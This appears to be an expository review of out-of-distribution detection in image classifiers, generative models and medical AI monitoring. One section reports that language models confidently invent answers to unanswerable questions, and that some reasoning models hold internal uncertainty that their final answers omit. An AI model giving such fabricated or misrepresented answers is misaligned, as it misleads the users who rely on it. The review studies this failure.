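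The construction still works on images in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until their CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

This result concerns confidence, so it doesn't rule out all detectors. Along the same ray, an input's features usually move ever farther from the training features, so a distance-based detector may flag an input that a detector based on softmax confidence accepts. Some classifiers also avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the logits shrinks with its distance from the input, as *e*^(−γ‖*x* − *x*_l‖²). Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives each of *K* categories a probability of about 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues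 describe a comparable guarantee for modern neural networks as an important open problem.

As a partial remedy, they trained the network to have low confidence on noise images and on worst-case variations of them. This raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1% without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 photographs barely changed, going from 85.6% to 85.2%. Training on noise thus helped the network detect images that look very different from its training images, but not new categories of similar photographs.

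### Doubt about the label and doubt about belonging

Li and colleagues think that these near-OOD failures have a more basic cause than distance. A classifier's probabilities indicate which known category an input belongs to, assuming it belongs to one. A detector has to estimate whether that assumption is true. A classifier should be uncertain about a mole that looks halfway between harmless and malignant, even though the mole is an ordinary case. But a cat-dog classifier can confidently label a photograph of an airplane if the photograph happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

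Real classifiers can be uncertain about ordinary images and confident about novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, and networks are rightly less certain about these. When Li and colleagues used such photographs as the ordinary inputs, uncertainty scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet category, as about ordinary images. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of novel images, a softmax detector that accepted 95% of ordinary images missed 66.5% of the novel ones on average.

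Distance between features has a similar weakness, because the network learned its features to tell its training classes apart, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

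To find out how much of this error a better formula could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of four ImageNet networks. It learned to tell familiar images from novel ones using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. The oracle still could not fully separate the two on difficult collections, and Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one cannot. The limit is also specific to one network's features, and a network trained on other tasks may represent the difference between familiar and novel images.

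A second part of the error arises because the features that distinguish novel images are mixed with many that don't. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to pick the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't tell which directions to use.

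### Ensembles, scale and sample outliers

One common proposal is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement. This disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from limited data. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited data from the familiar categories, the members would converge on the same parameters and stop disagreeing, although novel inputs would still exist. They approximated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a probability distribution over its parameters. As the training set grew, detection of novel inputs got worse and approached the level of a single model.

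That experiment varied only one linear layer on top of fixed features, and data can constrain a linear layer quite tightly. Full networks have many parameter settings that give the same predictions on the training images but may give different ones elsewhere, so their ensembles probably lose less. Even so, when Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs, they found fooling images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

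Larger networks and broader training data help more. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside the 1,000 standard categories, a softmax detector missed 77.4% of novel images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. When the detector used the largest logit as its score, the miss rates with the same two networks were 80.4% and 44.8%. Even with the largest network, the oracle had an error of over 5%, and the best real detector did worse.

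Training on sample outliers produced the largest gains in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests, and Li and colleagues confirm that it improves detection for most collections of novel images. In their tests, it did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of familiar categories, because it had trained the network to assign low confidence to a wide range of inputs.

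How well an explicit "other" category works also depends on the choice of examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" category. The network correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Supporters of these methods can reasonably argue that a detector is useful if it catches most novel inputs, even if it measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues also call broad pre-training useful, and their findings are largely compatible with this argument. They showed that nothing in a classifier's training guarantees detection and that some errors survive in the largest networks they tested. Pre-training and training with outliers make those errors much rarer when the training data include something similar to the novel input. On ImageNet-OOD,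 for example, detection improved sharply for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "novel" photographs came. A dermatology clinic that collected images of eczema and scars for training could expect good detection of both, but it would have less reason to expect it for a condition that nobody thought to include.

### Why density models can prefer foreign images

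Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that density models might recognise fooling images, but such models could not yet handle images as complex as ImageNet's. Better models were available four years later, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that these models could fail badly.

A generative model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, typically assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value in an image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 and house numbers scored 2.39. The difference of about one bit applies to each of the 3,072 values in an image, so the model rated a typical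 house number as more than 2^3,000 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, with several other pairs of datasets, and with an average over five separately trained models.

A model can be confident about an unfamiliar input because a point can have a high density even if the model would almost never generate anything near it. Suppose the 3,072 values of an ordinary image vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while those of a foreign image have a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a perfect model of the ordinary images, the log-density of a value *x* is −*x*²/2 plus a constant. The first term averages −0.5 for ordinary images and −0.125 for foreign ones, so the foreign images score higher. But ordinary images lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre, and foreign ones about 28. Practically no ordinary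 images lie as close to the centre as the foreign ones do, because the region around the centre has very little volume, even though the density is highest there.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a more general version for two collections with the same mean:

average log-likelihood of foreign images − that of training images ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log *p*(*x*₀) (Σ_foreign − Σ_train)]

Here *x*₀ is the shared mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of each collection, and ∇² log *p* describes how sharply the log-density curves. Near a peak the curvature is negative. If the foreign images vary less than the training images, the difference in covariance is also negative, so the product is positive and the foreign images get the higher likelihood. This applies to house numbers, whose mean is close to CIFAR-10's and whose variance is lower in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first). The formula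 is a local approximation, and Nalisnick and colleagues worked it out fully only for a simplified version of Glow, but its predictions are correct. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, whose images vary more. Turning photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

Other researchers link the effect to image complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always get the highest likelihoods and complex ones tend to get the lowest. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) notes that a model trained on one collection of images may compress images from another collection better than images from the first. A model can learn from any photographs that neighbouring pixels tend to match, and photographs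 of house numbers consist mostly of smooth areas where they do.

Both accounts suggest a correction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually low or high compared with the training data. This method caught the out-of-distribution images in several of the difficult cases. Adjusting the likelihood for an image's complexity also worked, with results comparable to the best detectors of 2019.

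Li and colleagues doubt that either density or typicality is the right quantity. In the example above, a uniformly grey image at the centre is highly atypical by distance from the centre but perfectly typical by average pixel value, and nothing in the data determines which measure to use. They also point out that the most accurate density model need not be the best detector. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it assigns −2 and +2 the same density. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 92.1%, because it ranks larger numbers as stranger, which happens to be correct here. A detector would need the ratio of the density under novel inputs to the density under ordinary ones, but the density under novel inputs is unknown.

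### Language models that answer when they should abstain

Language models also tend to give confident, unsupported answers when their training didn't cover the relevant fact or when the question has no answer. They should instead abstain, which can mean declining to answer, expressing uncertainty or asking for missing details. Some of these questions are not novel in the sense used for images. For example, an arithmetic problem with a number left out looks much like a complete one.

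*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises, some concerned events after the model's training, and others lacked necessary information. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted everything except the final question. Performance ranged from near-perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to near zero on medical questions that lacked details about the patient. Increasing a model's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

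Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing information, and their written reasoning sometimes expressed uncertainty that their final answers omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't state it. Instructions that described when to abstain improved the results, so part of the failure comes from the models' default behavior.

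Models are probably confident about unfamiliar inputs because training and testing reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, points out that most tests give no penalty for a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the firm's own test of difficult factual questions, which uses this penalty and scores models from −100 to 100. Only three of the models it tested scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best scored 4.8.

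Scores have since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from which the firm removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, when it could have abstained. Its lead comes mainly from broader knowledge. Two versions of Gemini 4 gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions they didn't get right, the lowest share of any model, so frequent guessing is avoidable. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, which suggests that a model doesn't need broad knowledge to do well on this measure.

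*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the closest equivalent to an out-of-distribution test. Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any description of the things these terms name is therefore made up too. The table gives the percentage of questions about made-up terms that each model answered as if the term were real.

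| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 33 | 12 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

Most models did far better when asked whether a term existed than when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, wrongly accepted 6% of the terms as real when asked directly, but gave a meaning for 42% of them. It evidently had some information that a term was unfamiliar but did not use it when the question presumed that the term was real. Newer Gemini Flash models did no better than older ones when asked for a meaning. Jung and Gonen did not test Gemini 4, and they note that web search, which commercial chatbots now often use, helps models abstain.

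Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma invented answers to 47% of questions about made-up medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But medical and legal versions of Mistral both did worse than the original. These results are relevant to real questions too, because models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on rare real ones (the correlation was 0.78 for rare concepts and 0.31 for common ones).

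Like any detector, a model that catches more unfamiliar inputs may also reject more familiar ones. Some of the models that abstained most on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts also abstained more often on common, real ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about real things, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama invented 30.0% of its answers and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions in the same test.

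## Why detectors miss small changes

Detectors do worst on inputs that differ only slightly from the training data, such as a skin disease that resembles a familiar one or a scan from a new machine. A detector that reads a classifier's features can respond to a difference only if the features capture it, and training doesn't push the classifier to capture differences its task doesn't require. For example, Li and colleagues did not train their network to tell cats from dogs, and it produced nearly the same features for both.

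### Features the task never needed

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a formal account of this loss. They divide an input *x* into class features *x*_y, which help to predict the label, and domain features *x*_d, which show what kind of image it is. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help a detector reject a holiday photograph. It does not help a classifier choose between two lung diseases, because every training image is an X-ray. Yang and colleagues treat training as minimising

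*L* = *I*(*x*; *z*) − β*I*(*z*; *y*)

Here *z* stands for the network's features, *y* for the label, and *I* for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises the network for storing information about the input, and the second rewards it for storing information about the label. Storing domain features increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best solution has *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0, meaning that *z* contains no information about the domain.

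Real networks compress their inputs less thoroughly than this, but the loss is still large. Detectors built on classifiers of medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which nobody would mistake for a medical image. Yang and colleagues also compared two kinds of features on narrow image collections (lower figures are better):

| Features | FPR95, images from another domain | FPR95, new categories in the same domain |
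|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, then fine-tuned on the narrow task | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| General pre-trained network, not fine-tuned | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The general network kept the information about domain but could not separate similar categories. Yang and colleagues therefore use both the general network and the classifier. The first detector compares the image with the training images in the general network's features and rejects anything farther away than 99% of them. The second detector checks the remaining images using the classifier's own features. The first detector catches the handwritten digit, but a photograph of an unfamiliar skin disease would pass it and depend on the second, which is still weak on new categories.

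Detectors sometimes miss a difference that is present in the features. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, fitted a linear classifier to labelled examples of familiar and novel inputs in 19 settings with text, documents and photographs. The classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and detectors fitted only on familiar data nearly always did worse. The gap was 0.1 points for house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs, but much larger for messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, which the network had not trained on. There the linear classifier reached 88% and the detectors 51% to 60%. As in Li and colleagues' tests, the detectors were fitted without novel examples, so they could not be tuned to the feature directions that mattered.

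### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

In February 2026, Anthony and colleagues reported that detectors often find small marks on an image more easily when the marks' colour resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This is the opposite of what one would expect, which is that a change is easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. They named this pattern the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes overlooked a person in a gorilla suit.

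Anthony and colleagues' main test used classifiers that separate malignant from benign skin lesions, trained on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The novel images contained ink or a colour chart. They labelled 11,355 images from three public datasets by the colour of the mark, and called a colour "similar" if it was close to the average colour of a lesion, a reddish brown. They ran 40 detection methods, in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks.

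Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest category average, had an AUROC of 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink combined. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, though the paper does not specify whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. Detectors tended to miss purple and black ink, even though purple lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black by about 9.

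However, only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple, and the red-ink images could have been unusual in some other way. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in several thousand images and changed nothing else. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for charts that covered less than a tenth of the image, because detectors caught larger charts in any colour.

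| Original chart colour | Before recolouring | After recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange or yellow | 96.7% | 93.8% (changed to black) |
| Green, blue, black or grey | 95.4% | 96.1% (changed to lesion colour) |

Colour therefore affects detection by itself, but here it changed the AUROC by at most three points. Other differences between the images may explain part of the 13-point gap for ink.

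Anthony and colleagues instead varied the classifier's target, using chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and made novel images by adding a small square at a random position. As the square went from very bright to very dark, the AUROC fell by 6.3% on average. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. Dark squares were now easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% from dark to bright. The squares had not changed, so the new training images must have caused the reversal.

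#### Which methods it affects

Methods that use a network's hidden layers, such as Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the mark had a dissimilar colour. Methods based on the classifier's output or last feature layer lost 1.5 points. Methods that change how the classifier is trained lost 6.5 points on average, and those that use a separate model lost 6.8, with wide variation in both groups. Only one of the 40 methods showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. It reconstructs each image with a diffusion model and takes almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance.

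The output-based methods were more stable partly because many had low accuracy to begin with, so it could not fall much. Maximum softmax probability beat Mahalanobis distance on ink of dissimilar colours, with an AUROC of 68.7% against 63.6%. On colour charts, it scored only 55% to 57%, while Mahalanobis distance scored above 95%. An operator who chose softmax for its stability would miss many marks that Mahalanobis distance, though less stable, detects easily.

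All these figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues chose the best configuration for each type of mark after seeing the results, which an operator could not do. The choice matters because with some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

#### High-variance directions

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to the way many methods treat variance. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images vary a lot. If red and black ink differ mostly in such directions, an image with black ink can be far from the training images and still get an ordinary score. In the skin classifiers, directions with more variance tended to separate similar from dissimilar colours better (rank correlation 0.47).

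Balachandran found the same problem in text and document models, using features that record how a network reacts when parts of it are switched off. The 10% of directions with the highest variance contained 86% to 94% of the difference between familiar and novel inputs. Yet 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis distance score came from nearly constant directions that contained at most 0.5% of the difference.

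Variance in the classifier's features is probably an incomplete explanation. The correlation of 0.47 is moderate, and the variance cannot account for similar drops in some methods that learn their own features separately from the classifier.

#### How far the remedies helped

The first remedy was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images at random. With mild variation, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 77.0% to 85.6% for red ink and from 63.6% to 70.9% for the other colours, but the gap between them did not close. Several output-based methods got worse. Stronger variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

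The second remedy was to find the five feature directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours, and to remove them before computing the score. Anthony and colleagues found these directions with the colour charts and tested the result on ink:

| Method | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, before | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 75.8% |
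| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 75.3% | 52.9% | 74.5% |
| NAN | 75.6% | 75.3% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

FeatureNorm and NAN, which score the size of the feature values, improved most, while XOOD-M got worse on both kinds of ink. The gap almost disappeared for Mahalanobis distance, but removing ten directions instead of five reduced the AUROC to 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for the rest. The method also needs example marks, sorted by colour, to find the directions. It suits an operator who already knows that coloured marks are a problem, and there is no evidence yet that it helps with changes in shape or texture.

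### Test sets with familiar objects and unintended cues

Some of the reported difficulty with near-OOD images comes from faulty tests. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly used as novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers. Many showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

| Collection of "novel" images | Share showing a familiar category |
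|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy version | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard version | 41.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the categories overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a familiar object appeared in the background. On Places, a perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would appear to miss about 57% of the supposedly novel ones, but all of those images would actually contain something familiar.

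The error also penalises better models. In one photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a strong network recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet category, and its high confidence counted as a failure to detect novelty. A weaker network wrongly classified the image as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar objects from Species, the miss rate fell by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for maximum softmax probability, so the faulty images had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

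They then built a replacement, NINCO, by checking 5,879 images one at a time. Even careful people find this hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 474 ImageNet photographs that earlier annotators had assigned to none of the 1,000 categories, and found a familiar object in 197. In their tests with a strong classifier, the lowest miss rates on 11 older collections ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%. On a pooled sample of images from the same collections, with the familiar objects removed, the lowest miss rate was 12.2%.

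A test can also mistakenly treat a category as novel when the detector's own data includes it. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 32.6%, well below guessing, on a collection of scanned documents in which memos were the supposedly novel category. The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what was ordinary, so it was right to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC for memos rose to 91.1%. A check of 24 standard pairs of image collections found no sign of this mistake, so it probably affects custom-made tests more than well-known benchmarks.

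Unintended cues, by contrast, make detectors look better than they are. Even the cleaned collections contain photographs from outside ImageNet, which may differ from it in composition or image quality. A detector could pick up those differences without recognising that the object is new. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by using the 655 mislabelled photographs from ImageNet itself as novel images, and every detector they tested missed more than half of them. However, those photographs had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they also resemble the familiar categories unusually closely. The high miss rate reflects both this resemblance and the lack of unintended cues, and the study doesn't separate the two.

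### Accuracy can fall without an alarm

After a covariate shift, such as a switch to a new scanner or hospital, each image may look almost normal. Kozyra and Reinert tested ten detectors, including their own, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The detectors' AUROC for single images was between 54% and 63%. At that level, a threshold low enough to catch most damaged images would also flag most ordinary ones.

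Detectors don't need to flag some of these changes, because the classifier still handles them accurately. In another of their experiments, moving handwritten digits around the frame did not affect accuracy, but rotating them reduced it. Scores based on the density of the training images did not distinguish between the two changes. Kozyra and Reinert's score, which accounts for the classifier's sensitivity, stayed near zero when the digits moved and rose as they rotated.

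Other methods estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data instead of judging whether the data is novel. One averages the model's confidence, and another counts how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

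| Shifted data | Average of ten methods | Confidence difference | Model agreement | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.19 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of the worst-served patient group | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

The model agreement method was almost perfect on artificial damage, but on slides from other hospitals it tended to rank the worst models highest. Optimal transport, which compares the predicted mix of labels with the known mix in earlier data, worked on the slides but failed on the X-rays. An operator who chose a method based on its results on artificial damage would not have known to expect either failure.

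Yu and colleagues suspect that models are overconfident about some groups because they have learned a misleading association. Most blond people in one training set of celebrity portraits were women, and models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence would miss these errors. The study shows that a model's confidence, or its agreement with other models, can be a misleading guide to accuracy on data from a new hospital. It compares many models on the same data, so it doesn't measure how often a hospital with a single model would miss a fall in accuracy.

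### Testing many cases at once

Software has a large advantage if it can examine cases together. Suppose a measurement such as average brightness follows a bell curve, and a new scanner raises it by 0.1 standard deviations in every image. For a single image, the AUROC is Φ(0.1/√2), or about 53%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flags 5% of the old images would flag 6.1% of the new ones. No observer judging images one at a time by this measurement could do better.

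The average of *n* independent cases varies much less than a single case. Its standard error is 1/√*n* standard deviations, which is 0.0224 for 2,000 cases. The shift of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore 0.1/0.0224 ≈ 4.5 standard errors. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it 99.8% of the time, assuming the old average is known precisely. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 860 cases. A clinic with 50 scans a day would collect them in about 17 days, while the model continued to process scans from the new machine.

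Batch tests lose their advantage when the novelty is rare. If one case in 1,000 deviates by three standard deviations and the rest are normal, the average moves by 0.003 standard deviations. Over 2,000 cases, that is 0.13 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A single-case detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 91% of those unusual cases. Batch tests are therefore better for detecting a new scanner that alters every image slightly, and single-case detectors are better for detecting the occasional patient with an unfamiliar disease.

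Repeated images of the same patient weaken a batch test because they provide less new information than images of different patients. If the 2,000 images include ten from each of 200 patients, with a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, the same shift is only 1.9 standard errors instead of 4.5.

#### Batch tests in practice

The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes CheXstray, a monitoring system for chest X-rays that compares recent cases with a reference set. It examines the technical data stored with each image, features of the image and the model's outputs. For categories such as the patient's gender or the angle of the X-ray, it uses a chi-square test to check whether the frequencies have changed more than chance would explain.

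For numerical values it uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *t* of |*F*_reference(*t*) − *F*_recent(*t*)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures *D*, the largest gap between the shares of each set that fall below the same value. If 30% of reference images and 42% of recent ones fall below some brightness *t*, and the gap is smaller at every other brightness, then *D* = 0.12. With 2,000 images in each set, any *D* above about 0.04 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would flag the change. With 100 images in each set, the threshold is about 0.19, so the test would miss it. Unlike a comparison of averages, this test can also detect when values become more spread out but their average stays the same.

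*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026) also shows the trade-off between sensitivity and delay, in classifiers that moved from one collection of satellite images to another. Detection rates generally rose with the number of images in each batch, but by very different amounts depending on the test. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest gap, detected the shift consistently even with the smallest batches. A test based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, rarely detected it until the batches were larger. The two collections came from different sources, so the shift may have been more obvious than a gradual change within one system.

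Large samples cause the opposite problem, because almost any change becomes statistically significant. In a sample of 200,000 cases, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations amounts to 4.5 standard errors, although it would rarely affect a diagnosis. Monitoring many quantities also adds false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% even if nothing has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends statistical corrections that limit the proportion of false alarms across many continuing tests. It also proposes that a significant shift in the data should lead to a separate test of whether the model's performance has declined.

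That second test is difficult without correct diagnoses for the new cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor, D3M, that is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift worsens the model's performance. Its trials include heart-disease data from several hospitals, the Camelyon17 slides and hospital records from successive periods. The *ODP-Bench* results are a reason to check any such monitor on the type of shift expected in use. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers, for example if doctors redefine a disease while the patients and their scans stay the same.

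Having experts label a sample of recent cases is a more dependable check. One method in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* does this periodically once a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has detected a shift. The sample can be fairly small if the decline is large. For a model that used to be right 90% of the time, a fall to 85% would be about 2.4 standard errors in a random sample of 200 labelled cases.

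## How people notice that a case is unusual

A person can notice that a case is strange without computing a score or setting a threshold. Psychologists have studied three signals that help: whether the case feels familiar, what overall impression it makes in the first fraction of a second, and whether it fits the person's understanding of the situation. Experimenters have measured the first two fairly precisely. Evidence on the third comes mostly from interviews with experts, which can explain how people notice a problem but not how often they miss one or raise a false alarm.

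### Familiarity

Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 snapshots over five days, for five seconds each. The students then saw 160 pairs, each with one picture from the set and one new one, and chose the picture that looked more familiar. They were right 83% of the time. After correcting for guessing, Standing estimated that they had retained about 6,600 pictures. Another group that saw 1,000 pictures was right 88.5% of the time, so accuracy was less than six points lower with ten times as many pictures.

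The share of correct choices between one new and one old picture is in effect an AUROC, and 83% is respectable but not extraordinary. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the new pictures were also rather unlike the old ones. A student could therefore have succeeded by remembering a short verbal description of each picture.

*Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) made the new pictures harder to tell from the old. Participants viewed 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then picked the object they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They were right 92% of the time when the new object came from a category they had not seen, 88% when it was another object of the same category, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state or pose. That is a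 drop of five points, and detectors usually lose far more between far-OOD and near-OOD images.

However, these picture-memory tests differ from a reviewer's task in two ways. Participants could succeed by recognising the old picture without noticing anything about the new one, whereas a reviewer usually sees one case at a time. More importantly, participants had to remember individual pictures, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether an image is of an unfamiliar kind. A dermatologist has never seen the next patient's mole before, even if it is ordinary, so not having seen an image before doesn't make the case unusual. The experiments show that people store enough detail to support a judgement about unfamiliar kinds, but they don't measure that judgement.

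This kind of memory also depends on the material. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* cites earlier findings that people are better at remembering objects that are conceptually distinct and connect with what they already know. Chest X-rays are much more alike than holiday snapshots, so a radiologist probably remembers individual X-rays less well than Standing's figures would suggest.

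The same study found that familiarity can mislead. Participants saw meaningless objects and, about three weeks later, took a recognition test that included some of them. They gave more correct "yes" answers to the objects from the first session, but also more false alarms. Similarly, a reviewer who once saw a rare rash in passing might find it familiar without knowing what it is. People also differ, and Standing tested one clearly atypical person who, after 1,000 snapshots, chose correctly in only 50 of 80 pairs.

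### The half-second impression

Radiologists often feel that an X-ray is abnormal before they have searched it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments in which Evans and colleagues tested this. The researchers showed radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, and asked whether they would call the patient back. The radiologists did better than chance at every duration, including those too short for a deliberate eye movement. But when they had to mark the most suspicious spot on a blank outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, however confident they were that the image was abnormal.

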